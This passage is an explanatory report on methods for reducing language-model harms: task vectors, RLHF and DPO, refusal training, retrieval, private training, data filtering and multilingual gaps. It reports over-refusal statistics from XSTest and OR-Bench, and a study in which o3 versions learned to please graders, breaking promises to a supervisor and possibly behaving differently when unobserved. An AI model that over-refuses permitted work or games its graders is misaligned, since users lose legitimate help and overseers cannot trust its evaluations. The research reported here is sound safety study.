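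The weakness is that training on toxic comments also adapts the copy to short, informal English, and subtraction removes some of that too. *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (2025) reports that plain task vectors could not reduce toxicity effectively in Llama-2-7B without harming reasoning and general knowledge. Its method compares the toxic vector with vectors from seven models fine-tuned on unrelated material such as physics books, removes what they share, and subtracts only the remainder. This reduced toxicity while preserving accuracy on the other tasks.

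Weight differences can also serve as a warning signal. *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* describes a way to measure how closely the weight change from a new round of fine-tuning points in the direction of a known bad trait. The paper cautions that this may catch only misbehavior that people can already recognize, since someone has to produce the examples that define the trait.

### Learning from human preferences

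Fine-tuning on examples works poorly for open-ended requests. Thousands of different stories about a dog would be acceptable, but training on one of them penalizes every departure from its wording. The choice of examples is also only indirect evidence of what people find harmful, whereas preference tuning uses their stated judgments.

In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one. Comparisons are more reliable than scores, because one person's 7 may be another's 5. Developers then train a reward model r to predict the choices by minimizing

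−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)),

where x is the prompt, y_w the response that people preferred, y_l the one they rejected, and σ a function that turns the difference into a probability. If the reward model scores the preferred response 2 and the other 1, it predicts the human choice with probability 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. With the scores reversed, the loss is 1.31.

Finally, the LM generates responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The aim is to maximize

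E[r(x, y)] − β·KL(π‖π_ref).

E[r(x, y)] is the average reward of the responses y that the LM produces. π is the LM in training, and π_ref is a frozen copy from before this stage. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over π's own responses, and measures how far the LM has moved from the copy. β sets how heavily this movement is penalized. The penalty is 2.3β for a response that has become ten times as likely.

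The penalty is necessary because the reward model was trained only on ordinary text and may give high scores to strange outputs. If β is too small, the LM learns to produce such outputs, and the reward rises while quality falls, but if β is too large, the LM hardly changes. In a lecture on alignment, Anastasopoulos describes choosing β as a delicate balance with no general solution.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. It starts from the fact that the objective above has an exact solution:

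π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β).

The formula resembles guided decoding, in that it multiplies the old probability by a factor for quality. It also shows what β does. If two responses start out equally likely and their rewards differ by 1, the better one ends up 2.7 times as likely with β = 1, and about 22,000 times as likely with β = 0.1. Solving for r expresses the reward in terms of the LM's own probabilities, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from the other's, so the reward model's loss becomes

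−log σ(β log[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)]).

With direct preference optimization (DPO), a developer minimizes a loss directly on the human comparisons, much as in ordinary fine-tuning. A targeted edit to the model may achieve a similar result. *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised variant of DPO* (2024) found that an edit to GPT-2's higher layers lowered toxicity while preserving perplexity, and that its effects built up across the layers much as DPO's did.

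This mathematics doesn't determine whose preferences the comparisons should represent. The slides raise the questions of who labels the data, what values those people hold, whether professional annotators and ordinary users judge alike, and whether every judgment should count equally. A standard reward model learns one score per response. If 60% of annotators find a joke harmless and the 40% who object mostly belong to the group it mocks, the model learns to score the joke as harmless. The annotators who rated African American English as offensive could pass on their bias in the same way, in this case to the LM's weights.

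Training against a grader may also teach an LM to aim for the grader's approval instead of the behavior its developers wanted. Ordinary tests cannot distinguish the two when the grader rewards the right behavior. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated them using versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run that trained its capabilities, without safety training. They fine-tuned one copy of each version on invented documents stating that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and another copy on invented documents stating the reverse.

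Each copy then faced a coding task that required breaking a promise to a supervisor. The late version broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents said that the grader rewarded completion, and 9% when they said that it rewarded honesty. The figures for an earlier version were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. In a separate experiment, training OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests raised the average shift toward what the grader rewarded from 33 to 86 points.

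These versions never went through the safety training that a released assistant gets, and the run was not preference tuning, so the percentages are not failure rates for a product. The result still weakens the case that good test scores prove fine-tuning worked. Højmark and colleagues point out that safety evaluations also have graders, so an LM that follows graders may do well on them and behave differently where no one is checking.

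### Refusals and over-refusal

Developers train refusals with the two methods already described. They add harmful requests paired with example refusals to the fine-tuning data, or they have people compare different ways of refusing. Anastasopoulos considers the approach widely applicable because application developers have less to do once the LM itself declines dangerous requests. He lists its weaknesses as well: most refusal datasets are machine-written, users can get around refusals, and LMs may learn to react to the form of a request and decline harmless ones.

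Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *XSTest*, measured that last problem. They wrote 250 safe questions that resemble unsafe ones, such as how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a computer program. Another 200 prompts were truly unsafe counterparts, such as how to kill a person. People read every response and marked whether the LM complied, refused, or did some of each. The results on the safe prompts were:

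| Model | Full refusal | Partial refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, original system prompt | 38% | 21.6% |
| Llama 2, no system prompt | 14% | 15.6% |
| Mistral 7B, no system prompt | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Mistral 7B, safety prompt | 9.6% | 9.2% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 2% |

With its original system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, Llama 2 fully refused 24 of 25 questions that used violent words in a safe context, such as a video game. Röttger and colleagues attribute such errors to models overreacting to particular words. Mistral refused few safe questions, but without a safety prompt it also complied with more unsafe requests than any other model tested. GPT-4 came closest to a good balance. It refused all but one of the unsafe prompts, but it also fully refused 52% of questions about the private details of fictional characters, such as James Bond's social security number.

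The prompts were deliberately tricky, so the rates are much higher than users would see in ordinary conversation. The two Llama 2 rows are the most useful part of the table. Both use the same weights, but removing a few sentences of instructions cut full refusals by almost two-thirds. Part of the problem was therefore easy to fix, and Meta dropped those instructions after this and other criticism.

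The models in the table are now outdated, but newer models show the same tradeoff. OR-Bench, which Justin Cui and colleagues presented in 2025, contains 80,000 machine-written prompts that seem harmful but are not. Among the dozens of LMs tested, those that rejected more toxic prompts generally rejected more harmless ones too.

One way to soften the tradeoff is to let the LM answer in part instead of only complying or refusing. OpenAI introduced this approach, called "safe completions", with GPT-5 in August 2025. Training rewards helpfulness and penalizes content that breaks the safety policy. If asked how to ignite fireworks, the LM can explain the general principles and leave out the exact specifications, without having to guess whether the user is a hobbyist or a bomber. OpenAI reported that this made answers to such ambiguous requests safer and more helpful. The approach helps less when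 the general principles are themselves dangerous.

### Looking facts up

Retrieval-based LMs take a different approach to stale and invented facts. They search an external datastore while generating, so a developer can update a fact by changing a document. Some systems attach the datastore to an LM that has already been trained. In one early design, kNN-LM, the final probability of each token is a mixture:

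P(token) = λ·P_store(token) + (1 − λ)·P_LM(token).

Suppose an LM has to name the host city of EMNLP 2023 but learned mostly from text about the 2022 conference. It gives Abu Dhabi a probability of 0.70 and Singapore 0.10, while the datastore gives them 0.05 and 0.90. If the datastore's weight λ is 0.25, that is too little to correct the error, and Abu Dhabi still leads by 0.54 to 0.30. If λ is 0.6, Singapore leads by 0.58 to 0.31.

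Other designs train the LM to rely on the datastore, which works better but can be very expensive. The slides therefore place retrieval at the expensive end and describe it as promising but the least accessible model-level method. That ranking is now outdated, because assistants routinely search the web and put the results in the prompt, which any application developer can set up without changing the model's weights.

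Pinter and Elhadad prefer retrieval to editing, partly because the system can cite its source and let the user judge that source. They acknowledge that it can be hard to tell whether a sentence came from the retrieved document or from the weights, and that GPT-3 often gave outdated answers even with current information in its prompt.

Retrieval also doesn't settle what the LM should do when the search finds nothing. Adam Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI argued in 2025 that LMs invent answers partly because tests reward guessing. If a right answer scores one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" score zero, guessing never lowers the score. If a wrong answer instead loses three points, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 75%.

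OpenAI's figures for SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, show how much the scoring matters. Its o4-mini model answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% wrongly, and declined 1%. The later gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined 52%. A ranking by accuracy alone would put o4-mini slightly ahead, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers. SimpleQA's questions are hard by design, so neither error rate describes everyday use.

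### Training with a privacy guarantee

Neither refusals nor retrieval removes personal data that an LM has already memorized. The survey names differentially private training as the most prominent remedy, although the slides leave it out of their model-level methods. A training procedure M is differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible results,

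P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ.

Adding or removing one record can change the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε, apart from a tiny allowance δ. The usual algorithm achieves this by limiting how much each training example can affect an update, then adding random noise to hide any one record's contribution.

According to the survey, the LM must be retrained for each piece of private information to be removed. Deleting chosen records exactly would require this. Differential privacy limits the influence of each record in a single training run, and the developer does not need to know which records are sensitive.

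Training with differential privacy still takes much more computation and makes a model considerably less capable, as Google's VaultGemma showed in September 2025. This LM has one billion parameters and was, at its release, the largest open model trained from scratch with differential privacy. Its guarantee has an ε of at most 2, which corresponds to a factor of about 7.4, and a δ of about one in ten billion. Google found no detectable memorization when it prompted the LM with the beginnings of training passages, but by its comparison the LM was only about as capable as non-private models from roughly five years earlier. The guarantee also applies to single sequences of 1,024 tokens rather than to people, so the LM may still learn a phone number that appears on hundreds of web pages, although one that appears in a single sequence is well protected.

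## Filtering training data, and harms in languages other than English

A developer can intervene at the data level by removing a record before training starts, instead of limiting what an LM learns from it. The slides by Anastasopoulos list four problems with web text: abuse, personal details, copyrighted work and dangerous instructions. Much of this is already public, but an assistant makes it easier to find and may repeat it in the wrong setting, as when a therapy chatbot suggests self-harm. Changing the data later means paying for training again, and the slides put the cost of training GPT-3 at about $12 million.

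### How developers filter a corpus

Training sets contain hundreds of millions of documents, so filters have to use little compute. A word list uses the least. Google researchers used one in 2019 to build C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They dropped every page containing any word from a list of "bad" words originally compiled to clean up a search engine's autocomplete suggestions. The list includes "sex", so the filter could remove pages about sexual health along with pornography.

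GPT-3's developers trained a quality classifier to recognize text from sources they trusted, such as Wikipedia and books, and discarded web pages that differed too much from those sources. Their Common Crawl data shrank from 45 terabytes of compressed text to 570 gigabytes.

Filtering for quality is a poor way to remove harmful text, however. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, built two quality classifiers and ran them on web text that mentioned named people. The one trained on Wikipedia removed 15% of the sentences but kept more than 90% of those that other filters had flagged as harmful. The one trained on pages popular with Reddit users removed 45% and kept 69% of the harmful ones. Deleting the same shares of sentences at random would have kept 85% and 55% of the harmful ones, so both classifiers removed harmful sentences less often than other sentences.

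A third method uses an LM's own probabilities to find hateful documents that contain no listed words. Ngo, Raterink and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration*, first trained an LM with 1.5 billion parameters on unfiltered text. They then wrote "trigger phrases", short statements of the views they wanted to remove, such as a white supremacist slogan. They attached each phrase t to the opening of each document d and removed the document if

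max_t log p(t | d) > −4.

The method assumes that a racist slogan is more likely to come after a racist article than after a recipe. The survey behind the tutorial describes the reverse, in which the LM is given toxic prompts and scores the documents.

Filtering at this threshold shrank the corpus by 3.7%. Eleven people labeled a sample of documents and judged 9.4% of the highest-scoring tenth harmful, compared with 0.7% of the rest. The score is therefore informative, but 83% of that top tenth was harmless and another 6% reported on hateful views or argued against them. At these rates, deleting the whole tenth would still leave about 40% of the harmful documents. Smaller LMs trained on the filtered text produced less toxic output than LMs trained on unfiltered or blocklist-filtered text. On standard language tests, they did slightly worse than the LM trained on unfiltered text but better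 than the one trained on blocklist-filtered text.

To protect privacy, developers search training data for patterns such as card numbers and email addresses. They also remove duplicates to reduce memorization. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes both steps, along with a filter for sexually explicit content. To filter harmful text in general, most developers still rely on simple rules such as lists of websites and swear words, according to *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026). Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports and found that most developers do not release what others would need to repeat their filtering.

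### Adding text instead of removing it

Developers can also keep harmful text in the training data and try to offset it. One proposal is to add counterspeech, meaning comments that respond to hateful ones. Another is to balance the data, for example by copying a sentence about a male doctor and changing the doctor to a woman. Researchers have used synthetic examples like this to try to reduce gender bias in dialogue and translation systems.

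The size of a pretraining corpus makes it hard to offset hateful text by adding counterspeech. If 1% of a trillion-token corpus were hateful, matching it token for token would take ten billion tokens of counterspeech. The slides therefore recommend adding data mainly when adapting a trained LM, where the datasets are much smaller.

### Whose text the C4 blocklist removed

In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), Jesse Dodge and colleagues compared C4 with a version made without the blocklist. They sorted 100,000 of the documents the blocklist had excluded into 50 topics. Only 16 of the topics, containing 31% of the documents, were mainly sexual. Others covered science, medicine, law and politics.

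The researchers also estimated each document's most likely dialect from its vocabulary:

| Dialect | Removed by the blocklist | Share of the final corpus |
|---|---|---|
| African American English (AAE) | 42% | 0.07% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% | 0.09% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% | 97.8% |
| Other English | 7.2% | about 2% |

The removal rates are the strongest evidence against blocklists in the tutorial's material, but the blocklist accounts for only part of the scarcity in the table's last column. The table's figures imply that AAE made up only about 0.11% of the documents before the blocklist was applied, so dropping it would not have produced a balanced corpus. Either the collected web pages contained very little AAE, or the dialect classifier, which was trained on tweets, failed to recognize it there.

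Dodge and colleagues measured how strongly each identity term was associated with removal. Words for sexual orientation, such as "lesbian", "gay" and "bisexual", had the strongest associations, above racial and ethnic terms. In a hand-checked sample of 50 removed documents, 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Several were about same-sex marriage or dating. The researchers advise against using blocklists on web data at all.

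Stranisci and Hardmeier also found a gender gap. The same word list removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. Some of this is the filter working as intended, since pornographic actor was the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions the harm filters removed. Perspective showed almost no gap, removing 0.13% of mentions of women and 0.11% of mentions of men, but it removed very little overall.

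### The organizers' case, and newer tests of it

The first of two main conclusions in the survey and slides is that aggressive filtering can deepen exclusion, because an LM trained on little text in a dialect will probably serve that dialect's speakers badly. The C4 audit makes this likely but does not prove it, since it examined the corpus and did not compare the performance of LMs trained with and without the blocklist.

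Second, filtering cannot fix factual errors. Even if every sentence in the training data were true, the LM would still have to assign probabilities to sentences it had never seen, and it could give a wrong birth year for an obscure person as high a probability as the right one. True statements also go out of date. Filters miss subtle abuse too, such as the slides' example "who cares about another dead woman?"

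Newer experiments show that filtering can be very effective for a different purpose, keeping an LM from learning a particular subject. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained LMs with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without documents related to biological threats. They flagged documents that contained at least two technical terms from a blocklist. The strict version of the filter removed all of these, 8.4% of the pretraining documents. In a milder version, a classifier reviewed the flagged documents in the last part of the training data and returned the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation for training.

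On a test that scored each possible answer separately, the filtered LMs did no better than chance on the unwanted subject, and their general knowledge did not noticeably decline. They also resisted attempts to teach them the missing material through 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens, over ten times what safeguards added after training withstood.

When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, the filtered LMs used it about as well as the unfiltered one, so a search tool could supply what the filter removed. They also concede that 300 million tokens is not much for a determined attacker, although suitable text may be expensive to collect.

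For toxicity, the evidence points the other way. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained one-billion-parameter LMs on a fixed amount of C4 plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an internet forum known for abuse. They then steered the LMs by shifting the models' internal activations away from a direction associated with toxicity. The table compares an LM trained without 4chan text to one trained with 10%. Toxicity is scored from 0 to 100, and a higher loss means the LM predicts ordinary text less well.

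| Training data | Steering | Toxicity on ToxiGen | Toxicity on *RealToxicityPrompts* | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| Clean | Weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| Clean | Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% toxic | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% toxic | Weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% toxic | Strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the LM whose training data included 4chan was more toxic, but with steering of the same strength it was less toxic on both tests. Li and colleagues' explanation is that an LM trained on more toxic examples represents toxicity more separately from other concepts, so steering can suppress it with less damage to the rest. Preference tuning with DPO also worked better on the LM with 10% toxic data, bringing its ToxiGen score to 27.5 instead of 38.9. Ordinary fine-tuning gained less than two points. The benefit began to shrink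 beyond about 10% to 15% toxic text.

This is a good argument against assuming that cleaner data always gives a safer assistant. It is weaker evidence about how much toxic text to keep, because the LMs were small, all the added text came from one forum, and Perspective did the scoring. The method also depends on someone steering or tuning the LM, so a person who downloads the weights and skips that step gets the more toxic version.

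O'Brien and colleagues offer a speculative explanation that reconciles the two results. Precise knowledge comes from a small subset of documents, and an LM that isn't trained on them cannot easily infer it. Toxicity is a tendency that needs no specialist knowledge, and an LM may need toxic examples to learn what to avoid.

It also fits with the results of *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026), which removed medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Rathi and Radford compared dropping whole documents with hiding only the medical tokens, in LMs of up to 1.8 billion parameters. With medical tokens hidden, the largest LM predicted medical text only as well as an LM trained on unfiltered data with about 1/7,000 of the computation, compared with about 1/30 when whole documents were dropped.

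The researchers next trained these LMs to refuse medical questions. The LM with hidden tokens refused them twice as often as the unfiltered one and still answered ordinary questions. The LM with dropped documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford think the LM with hidden tokens only had to tell familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones. That distinction would not work for toxicity, because toxic text consists largely of words that also appear in harmless text.

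Their experiment incidentally supports the organizers' point about factual errors. Filtering a subject out of the training data removes an LM's knowledge of it but does not make the LM's answers accurate. Asked about health, some filtered LMs gave fluent, false answers, for instance that dry lips can be a symptom of cancer.

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) also question filtering for quality in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*. They trained LMs of different sizes on a sample of Common Crawl and on five filtered versions of it. Small LMs did better with filtered text, but LMs with at least 330 million parameters did best with the unfiltered sample if they trained long enough. For the full collection of 240 trillion tokens, the researchers estimate that training on unfiltered text could become better at about 10^30 operations, far beyond current training runs. They measured how well the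 LMs predicted text, not how harmful their output was. If the result holds at scale, developers will have less reason to discard text in dialects that a classifier rates as low quality.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* treats data curation as a powerful safeguard but warns that experiments with it are expensive, error-prone and slow to give results. In October 2026, Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic showed that training data can pass a safety screen and still make an LM misaligned.

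### Higher costs and less reliable facts outside English

These filtering experiments mostly use English text. About 40 slides at the end of Anastasopoulos's deck cover other languages, which the EMNLP timetable does not list as a topic. Multilingual LMs cover around 100 of the more than 6,500 languages that people speak or sign. Anastasopoulos calls LMs such as GPT and LLaMA "accidentally multilingual", because their coverage of other languages is largely a by-product of collecting web text.

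One consequence is that the same message costs more in languages such as Hindi than in English. Many tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, start from single bytes and merge sequences that are frequent in their training text. An English letter takes one byte, while a character in the script used for Hindi takes three. If the tokenizer has seen little Hindi, it merges few of these bytes and breaks words into many small tokens. Companies charge by the token, so the extra tokens raise the price, and less text fits into the LM's input.

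Anastasopoulos cites *Do All Languages Cost the Same?* (2023), in which Orevaoghene Ahia and colleagues, including Kumar and Tsvetkov, found that speakers of many languages paid more for worse results. OpenAI's May 2024 announcement of GPT-4o gives an example of the difference. A short greeting took 27 tokens in English and 145 in Gujarati with the company's previous tokenizer, but 24 and 33 with the new one. Developers can therefore remove most of the gap in token counts by designing the tokenizer with a language in mind.

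LMs are also less accurate in languages other than English. An LM is factually consistent if it gives the same answer when someone rewords the question. In the studies that Anastasopoulos cites, multilingual LMs were less consistent in English than English-only LMs, and even less consistent in other languages. Tests of factual knowledge and of summaries showed similar gaps. These studies date from 2023 or earlier, so they are weak evidence about the size of the gap in current assistants. Users could sometimes get better results by writing their instructions in English, but that doesn't help people who don't know English.

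### Filters, biases and remedies that do not transfer

Filters for most other languages are cruder than those for English. MADLAD-400, a large multilingual corpus, used only keyword lists. These lists were incomplete and contained mistakes, so they missed much harmful text and, in many languages, flagged a lot of harmless text. Wrongly removing text also does more harm in a language that has little of it. The translation project No Language Left Behind compiled toxic-word lists for 200 languages. Developers could also use these to check an LM's output, but such lists can cause the problems already seen with C4.

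Biases differ between cultures, and a remedy designed for one may be useless in another. For example, American research on discrimination mostly ignores caste, which matters a great deal in India. Studies of multilingual LMs found that their moral judgments and their associations between gender and career differed across languages. Training a separate model for each language does not fully solve the problem, since even an Arabic-only LM showed a Western bias in its cultural references. The slides recommend looking beyond Wikipedia for training text.

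Model edits carry over only partly from one language to another. If a developer corrects a fact in English, the LM may still give the old answer in Turkish. One method makes the edit in English and penalizes answers in other languages that disagree with it, which helps but does not always work.

Safety and instruction tuning have a similar problem. The Okapi project translated English instructions into many languages and used the translations for fine-tuning and preference tuning. Translation is a cheap way to get data, but it also carries over English speakers' choice of topics and their ideas of what is offensive. Safeguards trained mainly in English can also be weaker in other languages.

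### Measuring harm in other cultures

Both the survey and the slides call for better evaluation. The survey notes that researchers routinely compare LMs' abilities on shared benchmarks but do not evaluate harms or remedies as systematically. The slides add that tests should be multilingual, culturally relevant and "not simply translated". Without such tests, a developer who applies a remedy designed for English to another language cannot tell whether it has worked.

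In *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (2025), Zheng-Xin Yong and colleagues reviewed nearly 300 publications from 2020 to 2024. They found that the gap in safety research between English and other languages had grown, although the problem was already well known for most of that period. They also found that even widely spoken languages other than English got little attention, and that many papers on English did not state which language they had studied.

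Some newer datasets come closer to what the organizers wanted. For *The Multilingual Alignment Prism* (2024), researchers at the company Cohere had speakers of eight languages write harmful prompts and mark whether each harm was global or specific to their culture. LinguaSafe, a benchmark from 2025, has about 45,000 translated, culturally adapted and locally written entries in 12 languages. The locally written entries are the most valuable for this purpose, because a translated question about American racial stereotypes is a poor test of how an LM handles caste.
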